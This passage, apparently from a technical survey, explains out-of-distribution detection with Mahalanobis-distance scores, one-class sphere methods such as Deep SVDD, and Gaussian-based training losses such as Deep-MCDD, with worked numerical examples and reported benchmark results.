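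In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) later directly measured the features of SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier with 1,024 latent dimensions. In so many dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length. If the Gaussian had mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, for example, the lengths would be about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The actual lengths varied far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes. Their distribution had heavy tails, as did the distances of individual coordinates from their class means.

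The assumption of a shared covariance also failed. Müller and Hein calculated the squared relative difference between each class's own variance and the shared one, averaged over directions and classes. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, a typical difference of about 51%. For a vision transformer (ViT) trained with a particular mix of image augmentation and regularisation, it was 0.05, or about 22%. That network's vector lengths were also roughly what would be expected from a Gaussian.

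The two networks also differed in how well they detected unknown classes. The unknown images came from NINCO, a set checked to contain no ImageNet class. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 58.2% of the unknown ones with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT, although SwinV2-B classified more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

### Directions of small variance

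Even if every class is Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance can bury the evidence that an input is unknown. Let $v_i$ be the principal directions of the tied covariance and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each. The squared distance is then a sum over directions:

$$D_k^2(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\big(v_i^\top(z-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A deviation of 0.1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to this sum, while a deviation of 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 1. For a member of the class, each direction adds 1 on average, however little the class varies in that direction. If most directions have small variance and don't help separate known from unknown classes, most of the total is noise.

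In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, whose classes are different but similar in kind. Unknown images were farther away on average in the 120 directions of largest variance. Known and unknown images had similar distances in the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance. The AUROC was 75.0%.

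Suppose the latent space has 640 directions and an unknown input adds 0.3 to the squared distance in each of the top 120, or 36 in total. If the latent vectors of known inputs are Gaussian, their squared distance over $d$ directions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 15.5 for 120 directions and 35.8 for 640. The extra 36 is therefore 2.3 standard deviations if the score uses only the top 120 directions, but is diluted to 1.0 if it uses all 640.

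Ren and colleagues' remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z)=D_k^2(z)-D_0^2(z).$$

Here $D_0$ is the distance under a single background Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class. Apart from constants, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the class Gaussian's density to the background Gaussian's density. The two distance terms cancel in directions where all class means coincide, because the variance within classes equals the overall variance there. Where the means differ, the overall variance is larger, so the background term is smaller and most of the class distance remains. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 81.1%.

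Because of this cancellation, the relative distance can miss points far from every class, as the two-class Gaussian example shows. The overall variance is 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. At $(3,20)$, the squared distances are 400 from the nearest mean and 400.9 from the background, so the relative distance is −0.9. At the class centre $(3,0)$, they are 0 and 0.9, so the relative distance is again −0.9. It therefore accepts a point 20 standard deviations away whenever it accepts the centre, as softmax does, because the classes don't differ in that direction. It can still reject distant points along the first coordinate, where the classes do differ. At $(30,0)$, for example, it is 639.

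The subtraction helps more when the network retains more uninformative variation. With a vision transformer pre-trained on other images and not adapted to CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the disruptive directions. On a genomics benchmark, however, further training lowered the plain distance's AUROC from 66.2% to 53.1% while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, although better classifiers are usually better detectors. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy to 69.0%.

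Another option is to drop the directions with the least variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, point out that when a dataset occupies only part of a large model's latent space, some variances are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies noise. They keep only the directions of largest variance that together account for 95% or 99% of the variance within classes, and choose between the two thresholds without using unknown data. With three image encoders trained to match pictures with captions, this beat both the plain Mahalanobis distance and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, though the gains ranged from negligible to large. With one encoder and ImageNet as the known data, AUROC rose from 82.8% to 90.6% on dissimilar unknown images and from 73.9% to 75.9% on similar ones.

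Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust the covariance separately for each input. They scale the latent vector to length 1 and take $r$, its component in the directions where the training data vary least. They then replace $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma-rr^\top$. Writing $\delta=z-\mu_k$ and $p=r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$, the standard formula for such an inverse gives

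$$\delta^\top(\Sigma-rr^\top)^{-1}\delta=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta-\frac{(r^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)^2}{p-1}.$$

Guo and colleagues argue that shrinking the covariance along $r$ makes the distance more sensitive to deviations in that direction. This is true only if $p$ is below 1. In their ImageNet experiments, $p$ is far above 1, so the adjustment lowers the distance. For large $p$, the adjusted distance is close to the distance left after moving the input along $r$ to the point nearest the class mean. The method probably works much as the other two repairs do, by reducing the contribution of low-variance directions.

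With ImageNet as the known data, it raised the average AUROC over four networks from 83.6% to 88.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from one network, ResNet-50, where AUROC rose from 68.4% to 87.4%. AUROC for a ViT stayed at 94.3%. Most of the ResNet-50 gain came from scaling the vectors to length 1, since a Mahalanobis distance on scaled vectors reached 82.5% without the adjustment.

Low-variance directions can help detect unknown inputs. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed the score using only the directions of largest variance, then only those of smallest variance. The number of directions needed ranged from a few to most of them, depending on the network. One ViT, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best with mainly low-variance directions. This is plausible because if known inputs hardly vary in some direction,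 even a small departure along it is strong evidence that an input is unknown. Without examples of unknown inputs, an engineer can't easily tell which directions work best for their network.

### The length of the latent vector

Müller and Hein traced much of SwinV2-B's poor detection to the length of its latent vectors. Inputs with longer vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were known or unknown. Many unknown images had fairly short vectors, so the detector accepted them as known. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of unknown images and got worse when they shortened them.

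When unknown inputs activate few of a network's features, their feature vectors are short. Short vectors lower the logits, which helps a logit-based detector reject the input, but they can also lower the Mahalanobis distance, which makes a Mahalanobis detector more likely to accept it. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case. Their activations are weak and their vectors short, and Mahalanobis detectors often accept them although they look nothing like the training data.

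Müller and Hein attribute the problem to large differences in average vector length between classes, which a tied covariance fits badly. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 and another, equally large, has 3, so the tied variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An input 4 units from the centre of the narrow class has a squared distance of 16 under that class's own variance, but only 3.2 under the tied one. An ordinary member of the wide class, 6 units from its centre, has a squared distance of 7.2 under the tied variance. If the narrow class has short vectors and the wide class has long ones, the detector will accept outliers near the narrow class and reject ordinary members of the wide one.

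Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every latent vector by its length, then estimates the means and covariance from the scaled vectors:

$$z\;\mapsto\;\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

The scaling cut the measure of covariance mismatch for SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the coordinates closer to a Gaussian. The measure stayed at 0.05 for the ViT that already fitted well. The scaling consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best result on NINCO was an FPR95 of 18.4%.

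Scaling to unit length also makes the acceptance region a cone in the original latent space, with no outer edge in the radial direction. For example, $(3,0)$ and $(30,0)$ both become $(1,0)$ and get the same score. As an input to a ReLU network is scaled up without limit, its latent vector eventually grows along a straight line, so its direction converges. The Mahalanobis++ score therefore converges too, to a value that may be on either side of the threshold.

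### Distances to the other classes

The scores so far use the distance to the nearest class and ignore the distances to all the others. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found that a known input is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from the rest, whereas an unknown input tends to have a less distinct nearest class. Starting from Mahalanobis++, they add a term for the variance of the squared distances across classes:

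$$S(x)=-\min_k D_k^2(z)+\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_k\big[D_k^2(z)\big].$$

Like the softmax posterior, this variance depends only on the differences between the squared distances, so adding it brings back some of the information that softmax uses. With ImageNet as the known data, the variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%, but adding it to the nearest distance raised AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%. The original Mahalanobis score on unscaled vectors had an AUROC of 80.24%.

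On CIFAR-100, the original score reached 66.9%, well below the 78.7% reached by using the highest softmax probability. Mahalanobis++ reached 82.8% and MahaVar 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar reached 91.1%, slightly below the 91.8% of a detector that uses the distance to nearby training examples without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

Kim and Yoon's theoretical argument assumes that class means are equally far apart, a pattern associated with neural collapse. With $C$ classes, this requires at least $C-1$ latent dimensions. ViT-B has only 768 latent dimensions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the variance term raised its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with about 1.2 on the two networks with more than 1,000 dimensions. Performance is also sensitive to the weight $\alpha$. For ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%.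 Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on validation data that included unknown images. They also tested a ratio of the two terms, which needs no weight and did slightly better on ResNet-50.

### When the score works

The results vary more between networks than between repairs to the score. Three of the studies tested the original score with ImageNet as the known data.

| Study | Networks | Original score | Vectors scaled to length 1 | Method proposed in the study |
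|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 4 | 58.4% | not averaged | 49.7% |
| Kim and Yoon | 3 | 62.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |
| Janiak and colleagues | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

*Average share of unknown images accepted when 95% of known images pass; lower is better.*

The studies differ in both their unknown images and their networks. The two with the worst results for the original score included ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, while all 12 networks in the third were transformers. For the transformers, the original score was already far better than the highest softmax probability, which accepted 52.7% of unknown images, so there was less room for improvement. In some cases, scaling to length 1 made the results worse. For two ViTs pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, it raised the share of unknown images accepted from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%.

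Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the known data that predict such differences. The product of two geometric quantities predicted them well, while accuracy did not. The first quantity is the local intrinsic dimension, which uses the distances from a typical point to its 50 nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions the latent vectors spread in around it. The second is how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale. Networks with a lower product tended to accept fewer unknown images.

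The role of steepness follows from writing the squared distance as a product:

$$D_k^2(z)=\|z-\mu_k\|^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the squared deviation that lies in direction $i$. If all variances are equal, the sum is the same for every input. If they fall off steeply, two known inputs equally far from their class mean can have very different scores, depending on how their deviations are spread over the directions. A wide range of scores for known inputs forces a looser threshold, which lets more unknown inputs through.

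The same study generalises length scaling to $z/\|z\|^\beta$, where $\beta=0$ leaves the vectors unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely between networks and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from known data by finding a turning point of their geometric product as $\beta$ varies. As the table shows, this worked slightly better on average than fixing $\beta$ at 0 or 1. The rule is hard to reconcile with the comparison between networks, however, because a lower product went with better detection there, yet within one network the rule often selects the $\beta$ at which the product is highest. The product is a useful empirical guide but does not yet explain when the score works.

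Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, show how badly the score can fail on data other than photographs. They trained classifiers on two collections of brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEGs), one labelled for abnormality and the other for dementia. They then altered the test recordings to mimic equipment or processing errors. The correct labels stayed the same, so this tested covariate shift and involved no unknown classes.

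One alteration was a high-pass filter, which removes slow activity. The Mahalanobis score ranked filtered recordings as more familiar than unfiltered ones, and stronger filtering made this worse. When the filter weakened everything below about 8 Hz, AUROC was 28.5% on one collection and 15.3% on the other. The energy score did better than chance on the same recordings, at 68.4% and 79.2%, which means filtering tended to lower the logits. Weaker activations and shorter latent vectors would explain both results. Bomatter and Gouk did not scale the vectors to length 1, so their experiment can't confirm this.

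Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because the original sign worked when Bomatter and Gouk instead changed the electrode against which the voltages are measured. Those altered recordings lay farther from the class means, and the score had AUROCs of 85.1% and 92.5%.

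## Training one sphere or one Gaussian for each class

The Mahalanobis score depends on how a softmax network happens to arrange its latent vectors. Researchers can instead train the network to gather each known class into its own compact region. This idea developed from a method for describing a single class with a sphere.

### The smallest sphere around the data

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, looked for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the training data. Whatever falls outside the sphere counts as an outlier. Their method, SVDD for short, needs neither class labels nor examples of unknown data. With $\phi(x_i)$ as the vector that represents training example $i$, $c$ as the centre and $R$ as the radius, it solves

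$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\; R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^N \xi_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The slack variable $\xi_i$ is the amount by which an example's squared distance from the center exceeds the squared radius, and it is zero for examples inside the sphere. Without slack, a single faulty measurement could inflate the sphere. The constant $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving examples outside the sphere.

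At the best radius, at most a share $\nu$ of the examples lies outside the sphere, and at least a share $\nu$ lies outside it or on its surface. This is because shrinking $R^2$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the first term by $\delta$ but adds $\delta$ to the slack of every example already outside. If $n$ examples are outside, the slack term rises by $\delta n/(\nu N)$, so shrinking reduces the objective as long as $n$ is below $\nu N$.

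Suppose five examples have squared distances of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 100 from a fixed centre, and $\nu=0.3$, so that $\nu N=1.5$. A squared radius of 4 leaves one example outside and gives a loss of $4+96/1.5=68$. A squared radius of 100 includes every example and gives a loss of 100, while a squared radius of 1 gives 71. The best sphere therefore excludes the distant example. With $\nu=0.1$, excluding it would give a loss of 196, compared with 100 for including it, so the best sphere includes it.

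If $\phi(x)$ is the raw measurement, the accepted region is a sphere around the data. A kernel, which computes inner products in a larger feature space, allows more complicated regions. But the user has to choose the kernel in advance, and computation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

### Deep SVDD and the constant mapping

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed mapping $\phi$ with a neural network $f$ and trained the network to make the sphere small. One form of their method, Deep SVDD, keeps the radius and the slack. It alternates between training the network for a few passes through the data with the radius fixed, and finding the best radius for the current latent vectors. A simpler form drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

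$$\min_{W}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|f(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|^2.$$

Here $W^\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$, and the last term discourages large weights. After training, an input's squared distance from $c$ is its anomaly score.

Learning the mapping introduces a trivial solution. A network that sends every input to $c$ has an average distance of zero, but it also gives every input the same score, familiar or not. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and describe three routes to it:

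- If the centre is trainable, the network can set all its weights to zero, and the centre can move to the resulting constant output.
- If the centre is fixed, the bias terms in a layer can produce the constant while the weights vanish.
- An activation function with a non-zero upper or lower limit can stand in for a bias, because a large enough weight can push it to that limit for every input.

To avoid mapping every input to the same point, Deep SVDD fixes the centre before training, at the mean output of the initial network, and omits bias terms and bounded activation functions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the training objective, for example by penalising batches whose latent vectors vary too little. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues,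 2026) adds a few labelled anomalies and rewards a gap between the sphere of normal data and a larger sphere that the anomalies should stay outside. A constant mapping leaves no gap, so it no longer gives the lowest loss.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, explain the collapse by comparing Deep SVDD with a proper density model. Suppose that $f$ is invertible and multiplies every volume by the same factor $J$. If the latent vectors follow a Gaussian with mean $c$ and variance ½ in every direction, the negative log-density of an input is

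$$\|f(x)-c\|^2-\log J+\text{constant}.$$

Deep SVDD keeps the squared distance from the density model's loss but omits the volume term, $-\log J$. If the network multiplies all distances from the centre by $s < 1$ in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance is multiplied by $s^2$, but $-\log J$ rises by $-d\log s$. The density model's loss therefore grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero and the outputs collapse to the centre. An ordinary classifier network isn't invertible and has no such volume factor, so it needs another way to prevent collapse.

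Compactness around one centre doesn't guarantee useful features either. Ruff and colleagues trained on one class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the simpler form of Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for SVDD with a kernel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, both averaged 64.8%. The kernel method had a small advantage because Ruff and colleagues used some test data to choose its kernel width, but the learned mapping still brought no gain on the photographs. A plausible reason is that a network trained only on pictures of deer gets no information about which features distinguish deer from horses.

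### One sphere for each class

Class labels provide some of that information. Deep SVDD applied to the gas data would draw one sphere around all five known gases, including any empty space between them. Five separate Deep SVDD networks would give five spheres, but the network for ethanol would be trained without acetone and might well map it to the same place as ethanol. Tax and Duin had already pointed out that negative examples can tighten a sphere, and in labelled data every other class provides them.

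Lee, Yu and Yu put all the spheres into the latent space of one network. Class $k$ has a centre $c_k$ and a radius $R_k$, and the soft-boundary version of Deep-MCDD minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[R_k^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big\{0,\;\alpha_{ik}\big(\|f(x_i)-c_k\|^2-R_k^2\big)\big\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\alpha_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$, and −1 otherwise. An example therefore adds to the loss if it lies outside its own sphere or inside another. Suppose two classes have centres at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and a squared radius of 1.44 each. An example from the first class at $(1,1)$ has a squared distance of 2 from its own centre, so its penalty before weighting is 0.56. It is outside the other sphere, so it adds nothing there. At $(3,0)$, it would add 7.56 for lying outside its own sphere and 0.44 for lying inside the other, again before weighting.

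The network weights, centres and radii have very different scales, so they are hard to train together by gradient descent. Lee, Yu and Yu therefore alternate, as Ruff and colleagues did. They train the network with the spheres fixed, then update the centres and radii with the network fixed.

The penalty for a point outside its own class's sphere has no limit, but the penalty for a point inside another class's sphere is at most $R_k^2$, even at the centre. When all radii are zero, the second penalty disappears, and a network that maps every class to one common centre has zero loss. The constant mapping therefore remains a lowest-loss solution if the centres can move, even though the objective uses labels. Training may still avoid it, because the centres start apart and stay fixed during each round of network updates.

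The choice of $\nu$ also matters more than it seems, because the formula divides by the size of the whole training set rather than the class. With five equally large classes, the examples of a class that lie outside its sphere can make up at most a fifth of the training set. If $\nu$ is above 0.2, shrinking the sphere therefore always lowers the objective, whatever the latent vectors, and the best radius is zero. At $\nu=0.05$, the objective allows a quarter of each class to lie outside its sphere, provided that no examples of other classes fall inside it. Lee, Yu and Yu set $\nu$ to 1 on tabular data. If they also used that value for the soft-boundary version, its optimal radii were zero on every table with classes of similar size, leaving only the pull towards the centres.

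### From spheres to Gaussians

Lee, Yu and Yu's main version of Deep-MCDD replaces each sphere with an isotropic Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. They take the negative logarithm of its density at the latent vector $z=f(x)$. In $d$ dimensions this contains the term $\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$, which is the same for every class, so they drop it and define

$$D_k(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}+d\log\sigma_k.$$

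This $D_k$ is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus the correction for volume that classes of different widths require.

The training loss combines two terms for each example $i$ with label $y_i$:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigg[\underbrace{D_{y_i}(x_i)}_{\text{pull}}\;-\;\frac1\nu\log\underbrace{\frac{\exp(-D_{y_i}(x_i)+b_{y_i})}{\sum_k\exp(-D_k(x_i)+b_k)}}_{\text{posterior of the correct class}}\bigg].$$

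The pull term is the negative log-density of the example under its own class, so it falls as the latent vector approaches its class mean. The fraction is Bayes' rule for Gaussian classes, with the bias $b_k$ as the log of the class prior. Its negative logarithm is the usual cross-entropy loss, with logits computed from distances.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Lee, Yu and Yu derive the pull term from the divergence between the distribution of a class's latent vectors and the class's Gaussian. For fixed latent vectors, minimising this term gives the maximum-likelihood mean and variance. However, training also moves the vectors, and this result does not establish whether they end up Gaussian.

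A single example shows how the terms work. Let the class means be $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, both standard deviations 1, the biases equal and $\nu=1$. A first-class example lies at $(1,1)$. Since $\log 1=0$, the volume terms vanish, and

$$D_1=\frac{1^2+1^2}{2}=1,\qquad D_2=\frac{(-3)^2+1^2}{2}=5.$$

The posterior of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-4})\approx0.982$, and its negative logarithm is about 0.018. The loss is therefore about 1.018, nearly all of it from the pull term. Repeating the calculation at other positions shows what each term does.

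| Latent vector of the first-class example | Pull term $D_1$ | Posterior of the first class | Loss at $\nu=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), its own mean | 0 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.982 | 1.018 |
| (2, 0), halfway between the means | 2 | 0.5 | 2.693 |
| (3, 0), near the wrong mean | 4.5 | 0.018 | 8.518 |
| (1, 20) | 200.5 | 0.982 | 200.518 |

Moving the example from $(1,1)$ to $(1,20)$ leaves the posterior unchanged, as with softmax, because the two deviations are equal. But the pull term raises the loss to about 200, so training strongly pushes the example back.

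Gradient descent learns the network weights, means, deviations and biases together, with no alternating steps. Deep-MCDD replaces the linear last layer of an ordinary classifier with one that computes $-D_k(x)+b_k$:

$$-D_k(x)+b_k=\frac{\mu_k^\top z}{\sigma_k^2}-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}-\frac{\|\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}-d\log\sigma_k+b_k.$$

The first part is linear in $z$, with $\mu_k/\sigma_k^2$ in place of the weight vector. The new layer has one extra parameter per class, the deviation $\sigma_k$. For five gases and 128 latent dimensions, it has 650 parameters instead of 645.

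For a new input, Deep-MCDD chooses the label with the highest posterior and bases the confidence score on the highest density:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\big[-D_k(x)+b_k\big],\qquad S(x)=-\min_k D_k(x).$$

Only the label depends on the biases, so the label and the score can come from different classes. Suppose the first class in the example above has a bias 1 higher than the second. At $(2.1,0)$, $D_1$ is about 2.2 and $D_2$ about 1.8. The system assigns the input to the first class because that class has the higher prior, but takes the score from the second. This happens only when the two classes have similar densities at the input, so it should matter little for rejection.

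Training also keeps every $\sigma_k$ at 1 or above. Lee, Yu and Yu say this is because $D_k$ should satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Squared distances don't satisfy it. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared lengths of the two steps add up to only 2. The lower limit is needed because the loss would otherwise have no minimum. If a class shrank to its mean, its $D_k$ would equal $d\log\sigma_k$, which falls without limit as $\sigma_k$ goes to zero. In 128 dimensions, each halving of $\sigma_k$ would lower the loss by about 89.

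### What the weight ν does

In the Gaussian version, $\nu$ sets the balance between the two loss terms and no longer limits the share of examples outside a boundary. A small $\nu$ makes the classification term dominate. At $\nu=0.01$, the example at $(1,1)$ has a loss of $1+100\times0.018$, or about 2.8, and almost two thirds of it comes from the posterior term.

Lee, Yu and Yu plotted the latent vectors of handwritten digits in two dimensions for $\nu$ equal to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. At the smallest value, the network divided the plane into a region for each digit, but the vectors spread widely and the learned means $\mu_k$ did not match the actual class averages. As $\nu$ grew, the learned means approached these averages and the vectors gathered into round clusters.

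The posterior term explains much of this pattern because it keeps falling as an example moves away from the other classes, even after the example has passed its own class mean. In the two-class case, with the means fixed and $\nu=0.001$, the loss for an example from the first class is lowest at about $(-0.34,0)$, which is on the far side of its class mean from the other class. At $\nu=1$, the lowest point is only about 0.001 from the mean. The outward push should be stronger with the ten digit classes, which are crowded together in two dimensions.

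A very large $\nu$ causes the opposite problem by making the classification term too weak. On the gas data, Lee, Yu and Yu tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that those above about 100 failed to produce a usable classifier. Detection of unknown gases changed little between 0.01 and 10. For images, they used 0.1 with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.01 with house numbers. They stress that an engineer can choose $\nu$ without unknown data, because it affects only how the network learns the known classes. Accuracy on held-out known data can reveal a value that is too large, but it is less reliable for detecting one that is too small, because a network with scattered classes can still classify well.

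### The earlier Gaussian mixture loss

The same pair of terms had appeared two years earlier. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, assumed that the latent vectors follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and trained image classifiers with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GM}}=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{lkd}}.$$

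The classification term $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the negative log posterior from Bayes' rule. The likelihood term $\mathcal L_{\text{lkd}}$ is the negative log-density of each example under its own class's Gaussian. Wan, Zhong and colleagues added it because the classification term alone does not keep examples close to their class mean.

Dividing the loss by $\lambda$ changes its scale but not its minimum:

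$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{GM}}}{\lambda}=\mathcal L_{\text{lkd}}+\frac1\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}.$$

With isotropic Gaussians and equal priors, and averaged over examples, this is the Deep-MCDD loss with $\nu=\lambda$. The typical values also agree, since Wan, Zhong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1. Lee, Yu and Yu do not cite the earlier paper. They changed the loss only modestly, replacing fixed equal priors with learned biases and setting a lower limit on the deviations. Their covariance is simpler, with one variance per class where the earlier method allowed a separate variance for each direction. Their larger contribution was to use the loss to detect unknown classes and to test it on that task. Wan, Zhong and colleagues had mainly aimed at accuracy and at detecting adversarial examples, although they suggested that a system might refuse to classify an input with a very low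 likelihood.

The Gaussian mixture loss also has a margin, which Deep-MCDD lacks. During training, the classification term multiplies a training example's half squared distance from its class mean by $1+\alpha$ and leaves its distances from the other means unchanged. In the two-class example with $\alpha=1$, the half squared distance of 1 counts as 2, so the posterior falls from 0.982 to $1/(1+e^{-3})\approx0.953$. The training example must then be closer to its class mean to reach the same loss. Wan, Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for the ten digits, 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet, because they expected a large margin to make training harder when there are many classes.

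On handwritten digits with 100 latent dimensions, the error rate was 0.68% with softmax, 0.49% with the Gaussian loss and no margin, and 0.39% with $\alpha=1$, so modelling classes as Gaussians did not reduce accuracy here. In the gradient, the classification term moves an example with a strength proportional to one minus the posterior probability of its class, and the likelihood term moves it with a constant strength $\lambda$. For the example at $(1,1)$, these strengths are 0.018 and 0.1 without a margin. Once the network classifies most training examples confidently, the likelihood term accounts for most of the movement.

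Center loss, an older technique, also pulls latent vectors towards class means, but is used alongside an ordinary softmax. Wan, Zhong and colleagues show that center loss equals their likelihood term, apart from a constant, when every covariance is the identity matrix. They object to combining it with softmax because softmax compares vectors by inner products while center loss compares them by distances, so the two parts of the training objective imply different geometries.

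A later version of the method drops the pull towards the correct class. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, wanted to maximise the density of the whole mixture. They found that doing this directly has trivial solutions, in which the latent vectors either collapse to the origin or grow without limit. They therefore used a lower bound on that density, which leads to the average squared distance from all $K$ class means:

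$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\|z-\mu_k\|^2=\|z-\bar\mu\|^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\|\mu_k-\bar\mu\|^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The right-hand side shows that this term draws every example towards the middle of the latent space. In the two-class example, it equals 8 at the first class mean and only 4 at the midpoint between the classes. It keeps the latent space from expanding and, according to Wan, Chen and colleagues, leads to equal distances between the class means. But any compactness within a class has to come from the classification term and its margin. For rejecting unknown inputs by their distance from a class, the 2018 version is the more direct design.

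### Prototypes and class means

Several other classifiers also compare distances to class centres and are easy to confuse with Deep-MCDD. The simplest is the nearest-class-mean rule, which averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest average. *Deep Nearest Class Mean Model for Incremental Odor Classification* (2018) applies this rule to the latent vectors of a network that identifies odours. When a new odour arrives, the classifier adds its mean without retraining.

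In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained networks to recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples. According to *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018), each training round starts with a small labelled set, and the network averages the latent vectors of each class to obtain a prototype. It then uses the distances from a further example to the prototypes to compute the probability of each class. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

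With squared Euclidean distances, these probabilities are exactly the posteriors of isotropic Gaussians with equal variances and equal priors. Snell, Swersky and Zemel found that learning a separate variance for each class and dimension did not improve accuracy. They suggest that the network is flexible enough to adapt its latent space to a fixed variance. Their loss has no term that pulls examples toward their class prototype, so an example can drift far from every prototype without increasing the loss. The nearest prototype gives a sensible label, but the distance to it is not trained to be a confidence score.

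*Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) learns the class means, called prototypes, jointly with the network. It adds a prototype loss that pulls each latent vector towards the prototype of its class. This makes the method similar to Deep-MCDD with a fixed deviation.

| Method | Class centres | Spread of a class | Separate pull towards the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | averages of a few examples | same for all classes | no |
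| Convolutional prototype learning | learned parameters | same for all classes | yes |
| Gaussian mixture loss (2018) | learned parameters | one variance per class and direction | yes |
| Deep-MCDD | learned parameters | one variance per class | yes |

All four methods can represent a class by a single point, which is a strong restriction if the latent vectors of that class form several groups. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) shows this problem with a dataset in which one class forms two groups and the means of both classes lie close together between them. Its remedy is to cluster the points within each class and keep several centres, though the user must choose how many.

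*Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) uses four centres per class inside a deep network. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, it classified 79.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 72.8% for DeepNCM, a deep version of the nearest-class-mean rule. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 95.8% against 93.7%. DeepNCM also estimates its means from one small batch of data at a time, so poor estimates may explain part of the difference. Deep-MCDD relies on the network merging the groups within a class before the last layer, which a deep network can do in principle.

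*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) describes early experiments with a rule that draws a ball around each prototype and rejects points outside every ball. It also describes an alternative that assigns one penalty to a wrong label and another to a rejection, then trains the network to minimise the total.

### Recent multi-sphere methods

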